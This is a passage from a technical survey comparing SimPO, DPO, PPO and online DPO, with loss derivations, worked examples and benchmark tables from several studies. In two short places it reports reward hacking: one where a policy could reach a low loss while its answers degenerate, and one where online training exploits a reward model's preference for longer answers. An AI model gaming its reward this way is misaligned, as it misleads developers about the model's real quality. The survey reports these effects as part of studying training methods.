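They put this reward into the Bradley-Terry formula and subtract the margin $\gamma$, which gives the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\Big\{\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|} - \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{|y_l|}\Big\} - \gamma\Big)\Big].$$

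Bradley-Terry models of sport use a term like $\gamma$ for home advantage. In SimPO, the rejected response gets this advantage, so the chosen one needs a reward $\gamma$ higher for even odds. With a margin of $\gamma = 1$, a pair whose rewards differ by 1 has a loss of 0.693, compared with 0.313 without the margin. The margin therefore keeps pushing the responses apart after the ranking is right, though the difference in rewards may fall short of $\gamma$ or exceed it.

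In SimPO, $\beta$ only scales the rewards and no longer comes from a KL penalty. It is usually 2 or more, compared with about 0.1 in DPO, because SimPO averages the log-probabilities of a response's tokens instead of summing them, and averages differ by much less than totals. Setting $\beta = 2$ multiplies each token's log-probability by 0.1 in a 20-token response, the same factor as in DPO, and by 0.01 in a 200-token response.

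For a single pair, the gradient of the loss is

$$-\beta\,\sigma\big(r_{\mathrm{SimPO}}(x,y_l) - r_{\mathrm{SimPO}}(x,y_w) + \gamma\big)\Big[\frac{1}{|y_w|}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{1}{|y_l|}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\Big].$$

Pairs in which the rejected response has the higher average log-probability get the largest weights. Dividing by length also changes how much each response contributes. DPO weights every token in a pair equally, so a 300-token response contributes ten times as many terms as a 30-token one, and Meng and colleagues cite evidence that long responses can dominate its training. *SteadyThought* (2026) similarly notes that DPO's reward depends on length because it sums log-ratios over tokens.

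The pair from the DPO example shows how far the two rewards can disagree. Suppose the chosen response has 20 tokens and the rejected one 30, with $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$ for SimPO:

| Response | Log-probability | Tokens | Average per token | SimPO reward | DPO reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | −40 | 20 | −2.0 | −4.0 | 0.2 |
| Rejected | −45 | 30 | −1.5 | −3.0 | −0.1 |

SimPO scores the rejected response 1 point higher than the chosen one. Subtracting the margin gives −2, so the loss is $-\log\sigma(-2) = 2.127$ and the weight is 0.881. DPO ranks the pair correctly, with a loss of 0.554 and a weight of 0.426.

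The two methods disagree because DPO's reward measures the change from the reference model, while SimPO's measures the current level. Under the reference model, the average was −2.1 for the chosen response and −1.47 for the rejected one. Training has raised the first and lowered the second, which is all that DPO requires, but the rejected response still has the higher average.

### Whether the mismatch matters

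Meng and colleagues consider this disagreement a flaw in DPO. A model generates text without a reference model, so they argue that training should reward the quantity that guides generation, which they take to be approximately the average log-likelihood. When they trained a model with DPO on UltraFeedback, the chosen response had a lower average log-likelihood than the rejected one in almost half of the training pairs that DPO's implicit reward ranked correctly. SimPO uses this average as its reward, so the two rankings agree by definition. *MDPO* (2025), which proposes a preference method for mathematical reasoning, also presents this alignment between reward and generation as the core of SimPO.

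Beam search keeps several partial responses as it generates text and commonly ranks them by average log-likelihood. But Meng and colleagues sampled their responses for AlpacaEval 2, at temperatures between 0.5 and 0.9, and used greedy decoding for Arena-Hard, which takes the most probable token at each step. Neither method searches for the response with the highest average log-likelihood.

Ordinary sampling at a temperature of 1 produces each response with the total probability the policy assigns it. In the worked pair, the policy is $e^{5}$, or about 148, times as likely to write the chosen response as the rejected one, even though the chosen response has a lower average log-probability per token. For this pair, DPO's ranking matches what the model would do, and SimPO's reverses it. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) raises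 a related doubt that ranking by length-normalised likelihood may not mean much in practice, because nobody knows how to sample from that likelihood.

A weaker version of the argument still holds. Decoding works one token at a time, and the average describes how probable a response's tokens are at each step. The geometric mean of the token probabilities is 13.5% for the chosen response and 22.3% for the rejected one. Raising the chosen response's average makes its tokens more likely at each step, which plausibly helps. In that case, the average is a useful training signal, but decoding does not optimise it.

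Chat models also seem able to perform well without ranking pairs of responses correctly. Chen and colleagues tested four released models, two trained with DPO and two with RLHF, on a validation set from AlpacaFarm. The models ranked 53% to 54% of pairs correctly by average log-probability, and 40% to 42% by total log-probability. So near-random ranking by average log-probability isn't unique to DPO.

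Forcing the ranking to improve can make a model's responses worse. When Chen and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO, ranking accuracy and the win rate judged by GPT-4 rose together at first. As the weights moved further from the starting model, accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell. They suspect that pushing the reward margin too far damages abilities the model acquired in pretraining. The result comes from a small model and 500 responses to training prompts, but it is a reason not to assume that better rankings mean better text.

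It is also unclear how reliably SimPO produces better rankings. Meng and colleagues report that its reward agreed with the labels on held-out UltraFeedback pairs more often than DPO's did. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) reports less consistent results for three models trained on UltraFeedback and each tested on three preference data sets. SimPO was more accurate than DPO in four of the nine comparisons. On UltraFeedback, it led by about 1.5 points with Mistral and Llama but trailed by 11 points with OLMo.

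### Which parts of SimPO do the work

Meng and colleagues removed each of SimPO's two changes in turn, and in a separate test added each of them to DPO. They started from Mistral 7B in two settings. In Mistral-Base, they fine-tuned the base model themselves and used UltraFeedback's original pairs. In Mistral-Instruct, they took Mistral's own instruction-tuned model and sampled new pairs from it. The figures are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in per cent:

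| Method | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 |
| SimPO without length normalisation | 11.9 | 19.1 |
| SimPO with γ = 0 | 16.8 | 30.9 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 |
| DPO with length normalisation | 21.0 | 21.7 |
| DPO with a margin | 15.2 | 23.0 |

Length normalisation matters most. Without it, SimPO does worse than DPO in both settings. The margin adds 4.7 points in Mistral-Base but only 1.2 in Mistral-Instruct, which is within the benchmark's standard deviation of about 1.4. But the tuned margin in Mistral-Instruct was 0.3, so setting it to zero changed little.

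The DPO rows are hard to reconcile with the mismatch argument. Length-normalised DPO still measures each response against the reference model, so its reward differs from the average log-likelihood, but in Mistral-Base it scores 21.0, almost the same as SimPO. DPO's disadvantage there was therefore mostly due to length. In Mistral-Instruct, length normalisation made DPO worse, and SimPO leads every version of DPO by at least 5 points. Meng and colleagues point out that the original pairs in Mistral-Base have a strong length bias, while chosen and rejected responses in Mistral-Instruct are of similar length. That explains why length normalisation didn't help DPO in Mistral-Instruct, but not why it lowered the score by 5 points.

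#### What length normalisation prevents

A loss that compares raw totals gives very different signals depending on which response is longer. In the earlier example, the chosen response of 100 tokens starts 30 points behind, so training has to inflate the probability of its tokens. If the chosen response is the shorter one, it starts 30 points ahead and the model learns almost nothing from the pair. Meng and colleagues found this pattern in the trained models. Without length normalisation, the policy gave the chosen response a lower average log-probability than the rejected one when the chosen response was shorter. With normalisation, the chosen response had the higher average at every difference in length.

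*SimPO: Simple Preference Optimization with a Reference-Free Reward* reports the rank correlation between a response's length and its average log-likelihood on held-out data. The correlation was 0.82 for SimPO without length normalisation, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for standard SimPO, which is close to the SFT model's value. DPO falls in between because the reference model also assigns long responses low total log-likelihoods, so taking the ratio of the two models' likelihoods cancels part of the length effect.

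A high correlation doesn't necessarily produce long answers. In Mistral-Base, SimPO's responses on AlpacaEval 2 were 26% longer than DPO's, despite SimPO's lower correlation. Removing length normalisation made them another 26% longer, with long, repetitive passages. In Mistral-Instruct, removing it made the AlpacaEval 2 responses 6% shorter, but the win rate still fell by 13 points. Some of the damage must therefore come from how the unnormalised loss distorts the probabilities rather than from length.

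#### How large the margin should be

Meng and colleagues trained models with a range of margins $\gamma$. The reward's accuracy on held-out pairs kept rising with $\gamma$, but the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose and then fell. Chen and colleagues saw the same divergence between ranking accuracy and response quality in DPO. Larger margins also lowered the average log-likelihood of the chosen responses. SimPO's loss depends only on the gap between the average log-likelihoods of the chosen and rejected responses, so, like DPO's, it does not penalize a fall in both that leaves the gap unchanged.

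The best settings varied a good deal:

| Setting | β | γ | γ/β | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.80 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Mistral-Instruct | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Llama-3-Base | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0.56 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Llama-3-Instruct, better labels | 10 | 3 | 0.30 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |

The ratio $\gamma/\beta$ is the target gap in average log-probability between the chosen and rejected responses. At a ratio of 0.5, the typical token in the chosen response should be 1.65 times as probable as the typical token in the rejected one. The factor is 2.2 at a ratio of 0.8 and 1.13 at 0.12. All the runs made one pass over the data in batches of 128. The last row uses the stronger reward model that Meng and colleagues later adopted for labelling.

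SimPO replaces the reference model with a margin, $\gamma$, that the developer has to find by trial. Meng and colleagues list this as a limitation. Their search ranges allowed 48 combinations of $\beta$, $\gamma$ and learning rate for SimPO, compared with 12 for DPO, which has no margin to set. Some of SimPO's lead may come from this wider search, which gave it more chances of a high score, although a few methods that scored lower were searched as widely.

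### The other offline losses

Earlier methods had used most of SimPO's components. RRHF scored responses by their average log-probability in 2023, and SLiC-HF compared responses using a margin and no reference model. The table summarises the losses that Meng and colleagues tested besides DPO and IPO. "Logistic" means the log-sigmoid comparison that DPO uses. A supervised term is an extra loss that directly raises the probability of the chosen response.

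| Method | Score of a response | How the loss uses it | Reference model | Supervised term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRHF | Average log-probability | Penalty only while the rejected response scores higher | No | Yes |
| SLiC-HF | Total log-probability | Penalty until the chosen response leads by a set margin | No | Yes |
| CPO (contrastive preference optimisation) | Total log-probability, times β | Logistic | No | Yes |
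| ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) | Log-odds of the average token probability | Logistic | No | Yes |
| KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation) | DPO's implicit reward | Each response against a shared baseline, so the data needs no pairs | Yes | No |
| R-DPO (DPO with length regularisation) | DPO's implicit reward | Logistic, with a smaller lead required when the chosen response is longer | Yes | No |
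| SimPO | Average log-probability, times β | Logistic, with a fixed margin | No | No |

RRHF, like SimPO, would treat the worked pair as misranked because it compares the per-token averages, −2.0 and −1.5. SLiC-HF and CPO would treat it as correctly ranked because they compare the totals, −40 and −45. Of these methods, CPO is the most similar to SimPO. Removing its supervised term gives SimPO without length normalisation or a margin.

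SimPO is the only method in the table with neither a reference model nor a supervised term to keep the policy generating sensible text.

### What keeps the policy near its starting point

Meng and colleagues credit a small learning rate, preference data that covers many kinds of task, and the ability of large language models to learn new data without forgetting what they knew. They found that the KL divergence from the starting model stayed reasonably small during training, but they measured it on chosen responses from a held-out set, not on the policy's own output. The measurement could therefore miss a drift towards responses that resemble nothing in the data, which is the danger raised in theoretical objections to DPO.

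The SimPO paper acknowledges that SimPO could in principle lead to reward hacking, where the model reaches a low loss while its answers degenerate. It reports no such collapse in well-tuned runs.

Their later experiments show how much depends on the learning rate. After they released their Llama 3 models, users reported losses on other benchmarks, so Meng and colleagues trained the model again at lower rates. They also tried several rates with Google's Gemma 2. GSM tests school maths and MMLU general knowledge:

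| Model | Learning rate | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Before SimPO | 26.0 | 78.5 | 61.7 |
| | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 38.8 | 77.9 | 62.6 |
| | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 44.6 | 77.0 | 62.3 |
| | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 53.7 | 57.4 | 54.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | Before SimPO | 51.1 | 87.4 | 72.7 |
| | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 71.7 | 88.3 | 72.2 |
| | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | 72.4 | 88.0 | 72.2 |
| | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 71.0 | 87.4 | 71.5 |

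Doubling the learning rate from 5 × 10⁻⁷ raised Llama's AlpacaEval 2 score by 9 points but lowered its maths score by nearly 20. The change had little effect on Gemma. Meng and colleagues suspect some underlying difference between the two models but don't identify it. A learning rate that is safe for one model can therefore badly damage another, and the chat benchmark would not show the damage.

The missing reference model does not explain all of this. In an earlier test on the same Llama model, with worked examples in the prompt, the maths score fell from 68.7 to 50.7 after SimPO and to 49.8 after DPO, even though DPO uses a reference model. The score stayed higher after CPO (67.4) and ORPO (64.6), which have supervised terms.

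Adding a supervised term to SimPO had a similar effect. In the setting with better labels, it raised the maths score from 55.7 to 64.1 but cut the AlpacaEval 2 score from 53.7 to 41.4. Anyone who wants a general assistant has to weigh the maths gain against the AlpacaEval 2 loss, and Meng and colleagues leave that choice open.

### SimPO as entropy-regularised RLHF

DPO comes from an explicit objective, whereas SimPO began as a heuristic. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, supply a derivation. They replace the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, a measure of how varied the policy's responses are:

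$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] + \alpha\,\mathcal{H}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big), \qquad \mathcal{H}(\pi) = -\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x)\big].$$

The optimal policy is proportional to $e^{r(x,y)/\alpha}$. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \alpha\log\pi^*(y \mid x) + \alpha\log Z(x)$, and $Z(x)$ cancels between the two responses in a pair, exactly as in DPO. The resulting loss is

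$$-\log\sigma\big(\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \alpha\log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big).$$

DPO's derivation gives the same loss if the reference model assigns equal probability to every response up to some maximum length. In this reading, SimPO uses a uniform reference model, which gives random strings the same probability as sentences.

The derived loss has no length normalisation or margin, which Çağatan and Akgün say are practical additions that don't follow from the theory. This limits what the derivation explains, because the version without length normalisation scored 11.9 in the ablation, below DPO. Length normalisation can't be derived simply by making $\alpha$ depend on length, because the term with $\log Z(x)$ would then have a different factor for each response and would no longer cancel.

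#### The online test

If the entropy objective accounts for SimPO's success, it might also work in online training. Çağatan and Akgün tested this with RLOO on summaries of Reddit posts, using Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the usual KL penalty with an entropy bonus, divided by length so that the policy couldn't collect more of it by writing more:

$$R(x,y) = r_\phi(x,y) - \frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

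GPT-4o-mini compared the results with reference summaries. Training with the KL penalty worked at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. With the entropy bonus, the 1B and 6.9B models quickly over-optimised at that rate, whatever the size of the bonus. They trained stably at 10⁻⁷, but the 1B model did about as well at this lower rate without the bonus, so the low learning rate was probably responsible. The 2.8B model over-optimised even at 5 × 10⁻⁸ and never beat the SFT model.

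Of the two terms, only the KL penalty pulls a drifting policy back towards text that is likely under the reference model. Suppose the policy starts to write a strange 50-token response, with a log-probability of −50 under the policy and −200 under the reference model. At $\beta = 0.05$, the KL penalty subtracts 7.5 points, while the entropy bonus adds 0.05.

Çağatan and Akgün tested whether the size of PPO-style updates caused the over-optimisation. They tightened the clipping range from 0.2 to 0.0001 for the 2.8B model, but it still over-optimised. They also reversed the sign of the entropy term so that the objective discouraged entropy. This stabilised the 1B model at the higher learning rate but did not reliably improve the 2.8B model. Each configuration ran with one random seed, so chance could explain the odd result that the middle-sized model was the least stable.

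These failures don't carry over directly to SimPO, which never samples from the policy and has no separate reward model to exploit. Çağatan and Akgün suggest that the fixed data and the margin do the stabilising offline. DPO's loss can in fact be rewritten as a reference-free loss with a margin for each pair:

$$\gamma_{\mathrm{ref}} = \beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x) - \beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x).$$

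For the worked pair, this margin is 0.2, and subtracting it from $0.1 \times 5$ gives the same 0.3 as before. SimPO uses the same margin for every pair. When Çağatan and Akgün trained Pythia 1B with DPO, the reference model's log-ratio stayed within a fairly narrow range, and they infer that in offline training the reference model may act mainly as a bounded margin. But they plotted batch averages, which would look steady even if individual pairs varied widely.

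Their offline test, which used SimPO to train Pythia 1B on the same summaries, is more informative, though it covers a narrow task and a weak model. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which is known to suit DPO, SimPO over-optimised at every margin from 0 to 2, and larger margins made it worse. At 2 × 10⁻⁷ it did much better. This supports Meng and colleagues' claim that a small learning rate is important, and it suggests that on this task the reference model lets DPO tolerate larger updates. Larger models may need less protection, since SimPO trained Llama 3 8B at 10⁻⁶ without collapsing, although maths performance fell, as already described.

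#### Putting a reference model back

Im and colleagues tried restoring part of the constraint. They trace likelihood displacement to a missing normalisation, because the objective ignores the total probability of all responses. Their variant, N-SimPO, adds the penalty

$$\lambda\left(\log\frac{\bar\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \bar\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\bar\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x) + \bar\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)^2, \qquad \bar\pi(y \mid x) = \pi(y \mid x)^{1/|y|}.$$

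If both averages start at their reference values and fall by 0.5, SimPO's loss doesn't change, but this penalty rises from zero to $0.25\lambda$. The policy can still raise one response and lower the other. Im and colleagues trained three models on UltraFeedback and also tested them on seven benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning:

| Starting model | Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Average change on the seven benchmarks |
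|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | SimPO | 26.3 | −3.3 |
| | N-SimPO | 26.1 | −3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | SimPO | 26.7 | +1.1 |
| | N-SimPO | 25.5 | +3.7 |
| OLMo-7B-SFT | SimPO | 5.2 | −0.7 |
| | N-SimPO | 8.7 | −4.8 |

The penalty made no real difference to Mistral. It improved Llama's results on the general benchmarks but slightly lowered its chat scores, while OLMo's chat scores rose and its general benchmark results fell. Im and colleagues explain that plain SimPO suited OLMo only with the smallest learning rate, margin and $\beta$ they tried, so training had barely changed the model. With the penalty, they could train it harder, which improved chat but caused more forgetting. A tie to the reference model therefore doesn't guarantee that a policy stays close to its starting point, because developers tend to use the extra stability to train more aggressively.

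## Controlled experiments that compare online and offline training

DPO and SimPO save compute by not sampling from the policy during training, but this may produce a worse policy. Comparing PPO with DPO doesn't isolate the effect of sampling, because PPO uses a different loss, trains on responses the policy has just generated, and has a separate reward model that can score any response. Later studies therefore used DPO's own loss on fresh samples, which changes the source of the data but not the loss.

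### DPO's original tests

Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with PPO on three tasks, using models of up to 6 billion parameters. In the simplest task, a GPT-2 model had to continue the opening of a film review with positive text. A sentiment classifier ranked the training pairs and also served as the true reward, so the researchers could measure how much reward each method gained at a given KL divergence from the reference model. DPO gained more than PPO at every divergence, even when PPO trained on the classifier's own scores, so errors in a learned reward model can't explain the gap. PPO fell short of the best policy for its objective, as it had in the test task of Ziegler and colleagues.

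The second task was to summarise Reddit posts. Both methods started from the same fine-tuned 6-billion-parameter GPT-J model. The human preference labels covered responses from a different but similarly trained model, so DPO's data were fairly close to on-policy. In GPT-4's comparisons, DPO's summaries beat the reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. Both figures are for a sampling temperature of 0, where PPO did best. At high temperatures, PPO's summaries were sometimes no better than the base model's, while DPO's lost much less quality. On news articles, which neither method had trained on, DPO won 36% of comparisons with the reference summaries and PPO won 26%.

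Rafailov and colleagues also checked GPT-4's judgements against those of people. They compared three sets of summaries with PPO's at temperature 0. One prompt asked GPT-4 only which summary covered the important points better, and the other also asked which was more concise. The figures are the percentage of comparisons that each set won:

| Summaries compared with PPO's | Human responses | People | GPT-4, simple prompt | GPT-4, concise prompt |
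|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, temperature 0.25 | 272 | 58 | 47 | 54 |
| SFT model, temperature 0.25 | 122 | 43 | 27 | 32 |
| PPO, temperature 1 | 199 | 17 | 13 | 12 |

If the 272 responses were independent, the standard error on DPO's 58% would be about 3 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain DPO's lead. With the simple prompt, however, GPT-4 slightly preferred PPO. Rafailov and colleagues found that this prompt made GPT-4 favour longer, more repetitive summaries than people do, and they used the concise prompt for their main results. With the concise prompt, GPT-4 agreed with people on DPO versus PPO 67% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other (65%). Both rates are low, since guessing would give 50%. GPT-4 also rated the SFT model lower than people did, by 11 points with one prompt and 16 with the other.

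The third task, dialogue, provides almost no evidence about PPO. Rafailov and colleagues trained a 2.8B Pythia model with DPO on Anthropic's data, but for PPO they used a model released by someone else. They found no prompt or temperature with which this PPO model beat the 2.8B base model. In place of PPO, they sampled 128 responses per prompt and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. DPO matched or beat this method, which requires too much computation for ordinary use.

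### DPO against a tuned PPO

Xu and colleagues suspected that weak implementations had made PPO look bad. They compared DPO with the improved PPO described earlier, which normalises advantages, uses large batches and updates the reference model during training. They also tested iterative DPO, in which the developer repeatedly samples new responses from the latest model, labels them with a reward model and runs DPO on the new pairs.

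In tests of a 7B Llama 2 model on Anthropic's dialogue data, a reward model not used in training gave average scores of 0.532 for the SFT model, 0.611 for DPO, 0.678 for iterative DPO and 0.718 for PPO. GPT-4 preferred PPO's responses to DPO's in 42% of comparisons and DPO's in 30%, with the rest tied. Against iterative DPO, PPO won 36% of comparisons and lost 28%. PPO and DPO were nearly equal when GPT-4 compared each model's responses with the chosen responses in the data set, with PPO winning 57% of the time and DPO 55%.

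The safety test shows how much DPO depends on its data. Xu and colleagues used SafeRLHF, a data set with separate labels for safety and helpfulness. If both responses in a pair were safe, they marked the more helpful one as chosen. Otherwise they marked the safer one. Separate models then scored the trained Llama 2 policies, with helpfulness measured relative to a released model called Beaver:

| Training | Helpfulness | Safe responses |
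|---|---|---|
| PPO | +1.69 | 99.5% |
| DPO from the same SFT model | −4.19 | 55.4% |
| DPO after extra fine-tuning on safe responses | −1.62 | 71.8% |
| The same, without pairs where both responses were unsafe | +2.46 | 80.8% |
| The same, also without pairs where both were safe | −2.86 | 95.8% |
| Iterative DPO, first round | −3.22 | 86.7% |
| Iterative DPO, second round | −3.27 | 99.7% |
| Iterative DPO, fourth round | −2.96 | 99.9% |

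Extra fine-tuning on safe responses brought the starting model closer to the preference data and made DPO's responses much safer. With the same extra step, PPO's safety rate rose only from 99.5% to 99.6%, while its helpfulness rose to +4.47.

In Xu and colleagues' main comparison, DPO scored −2.86 for helpfulness, and they conclude that PPO's responses are more helpful. But they trained this DPO model without the pairs in which both responses were safe, which were the only ones ranked by helpfulness. DPO trained with those pairs scored +2.46, although a fifth of its responses were unsafe. PPO still had the better combination of helpfulness and safety, although iterative DPO was slightly safer, but leaving out the pairs exaggerates PPO's lead in helpfulness.

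PPO's largest leads were in competitive programming. The table gives the percentage of introductory APPS problems that each Code Llama model solved within five attempts. For CodeContest, the model wrote 1,000 programs per problem and submitted ten that passed the public tests.

| Method | APPS, 7B | APPS, 13B | APPS, 34B | CodeContest, 34B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 30.0 | 33.7 | 38.6 | 15.2 |
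| DPO | – | – | – | 0.0 |
| Iterative DPO | 20.9 | 33.0 | 34.2 | 3.2 |
| PPO | 29.4 | 36.4 | 44.4 | 22.4 |

PPO helped only the two larger models. DPO scored zero on CodeContest, far below the starting model's 15.2%, and Xu and colleagues report that the DPO model wrote many meaningless code snippets. The DPO run seems to have failed, so its score is poor evidence of what DPO can achieve on code.

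The way the preference pairs were made may have contributed to DPO's weaker results. On CodeContest, DPO's correct and incorrect programs both came from the data set, not from the policy. On APPS, iterative DPO used the model's own programs, but when none of its five attempts was correct, the chosen response was a solution from the data set. In those pairs, the policy could learn to tell the two programs apart by style instead of correctness. PPO avoided this problem because it learned directly from the results of running its own code. These tests used exact rewards, so they provide little evidence about PPO with a learned reward model.

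### Giving both methods the same labels

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, made a more even comparison. They started both methods from Tülu 2 13B, a fine-tuned Llama 2 model, and trained them on the same labelled pairs from five data sets, with at most 60,908 pairs in each. PPO's reward model learned from those pairs, and the policy then wrote responses to the same prompts. PPO therefore had extra responses to learn from but no extra labels. The scores are averages over six categories of ability, covering 11 benchmarks:

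| Data set | Source of the data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | Votes on a website | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | People comparing chatbots | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| Anthropic's dialogue data | Human labellers | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | Language models | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | Language models | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO did better on all five, by a statistically significant average of 0.7 points. It gained 2.9 points in coding and 1.3 in reasoning but lost 2.5 in truthfulness. The PPO models were far more likely to work through a maths problem step by step, which may explain the gain in reasoning.

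PPO also led by 2.3 points in safety, but that lead came entirely from the Chatbot Arena data set, where DPO's safety score fell to 67.3 and PPO's fell to 79.4. DPO outscored PPO by 0.9 points on Chatbot Arena when safety was excluded.

The choice of data mattered much more than the choice of algorithm. With DPO, moving from Stack Exchange to UltraFeedback raised the average by 4.3 points, about six times the gain from switching to PPO. Ivison and colleagues tried DPO on 14 data sets in all, and the averages ranged from 51.5 to 61.0.

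They then varied PPO's reward model. Using a 13B reward model trained on UltraFeedback to pick the best of 16 responses from the SFT model raised the average score on long-form tasks by 5.8 points, and using a 70B one raised it by 10.3. Yet PPO with the 70B model averaged 62.8 on the full set of benchmarks, only 0.6 more than with the 13B one. Much of that gain came from school maths, where the score rose from 53% to 58%. Training the 13B reward model on a wider mix of data raised its accuracy on RewardBench, a test of reward models, from 61.0 to 79.8, but the policy trained with it was slightly worse. A reward model that ranks fixed responses better may not be better for training a policy, whose responses keep changing.

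PPO can also train on prompts without labelled responses, which Ivison and colleagues used to target school maths. With prompts from the GSM8k training set and a 70B reward model, their best policy solved 62% of the test problems, compared with 46% for the SFT model. The extra prompts are useful only when the reward model can judge the answers, and smaller reward models performed badly on prompts unlike their training data. Adding maths and coding prompts also did not improve general performance, and with a Llama 3 8B policy it lowered the average from 65.8 to 58.9.

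### Online DPO

The 0.7-point difference combines the effects of the loss, the fresh samples and the reward model. Running DPO on newly sampled responses allows researchers to vary the data and the loss separately:

| | Responses written before training | Responses from a current or recent policy |
|---|---|---|
| DPO's loss | Offline DPO | Iterative, semi-online and online DPO |
| Policy-gradient loss | Rarely used, since PPO assumes nearly fresh samples | PPO, RLOO, GRPO |

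Comparing offline DPO with online DPO measures the effect of fresh samples, and comparing online DPO with GRPO measures the effect of the loss. The first comparison is fair only if the same reward model labels the responses in both cases. Otherwise, the two versions also differ in where their labels come from.

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) met this condition. One copy of the model trained while a second copy generated the responses, and the researchers varied how often they copied the new weights to the second copy. They did this after every update in online DPO, after every 5, 10 or 100 updates in semi-online DPO, and never in offline DPO. Iterative DPO is a slower version of semi-online DPO. It usually makes a complete pass through the data before sampling again.

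All the runs started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The chat runs used 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. A reward model called Athene-RM-8B scored several responses to each prompt, and DPO trained on the best and the worst. For maths, a program checked the answers, and DPO trained on one correct and one incorrect response to each prompt. Training skipped prompts whose responses were all correct or all wrong.

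| Method | Updates between copies | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | Never copied | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | – | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
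| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Offline DPO achieved between 44% and 56% of online DPO's improvement on these four tests. The offline responses came from the starting model, so they were on-policy at the first update. They became off-policy only because training changed the model, and this was enough to lose about half the gain. Sampling responses from the starting model before training therefore doesn't fully replace sampling during training.

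Slightly old samples did little harm. On maths, copying the weights to the generating model every 100 updates worked as well as copying them after each one. That model can then answer all the prompts for the next 100 updates in parallel. On chat, where a full pass through the 1,000 prompts took only 32 updates, copying the weights every 100 updates made training unstable.

The choice of loss had a smaller and less consistent effect. GRPO trailed online DPO by 8 points on AlpacaEval 2, led it by 4 on Arena-Hard and was within a point of it on the two maths tests. Lanchantin and colleagues also combined the two losses on maths and found no substantial difference.

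The study covers only one starting model, and its margins of error for maths reflect variation between sampled answers, not between training runs. In some runs, the researchers also updated DPO's reference model whenever they updated the model that generates the responses. This loosens the penalty for moving away from the starting model, so it may account for part of the online gain. On maths, however, online DPO with a fixed reference model sometimes collapsed to very short responses with lower rewards.

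On chat tasks, online training made responses longer because the policy exploited the reward model's bias toward length. Lanchantin and colleagues used a length-adjusted reward to choose the final version of each model, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

Online training also damaged abilities that the reward model didn't measure. Online DPO on chat alone lowered the Math500 score from 47.4 to 35.0. Training on chat and maths together gave a score of 57.3, almost the same as training on maths alone.

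For tasks where one attempt takes many steps, even semi-online sampling can take a lot of compute. *OffSeeker* (2026) describes a fully offline alternative for research agents, which are models that search for and combine information. The SFT model makes several attempts at each task, and another language model scores them. Pairing the two best attempts with the two worst gives four pairs per task, about 21,000 in total, for DPO training. Lanchantin and colleagues used the same kind of data in their offline runs, so this data may have the same limitation once the policy starts to change.

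### Why fresh samples help

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, tested several explanations for the online advantage. They adapted the synthetic set-up of Gao and colleagues, in which a large "gold" model is used in place of people. A gold model with 11 billion parameters labelled pairs from four data sets: Reddit summaries, Chatbot Arena conversations, Anthropic's helpfulness data and its harmlessness data. The policies were T5 models with 770 million parameters.

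All policies were trained with IPO's loss. In the offline version, the policy learned directly from the gold model's labels. In the online version, a 770M proxy model was first trained on the same labels, then ranked pairs of responses that the policy generated during training. The offline version thus had more accurate labels. The researchers also tuned it more, trying several learning rates, penalties and training lengths, but used only one setting for the online version.

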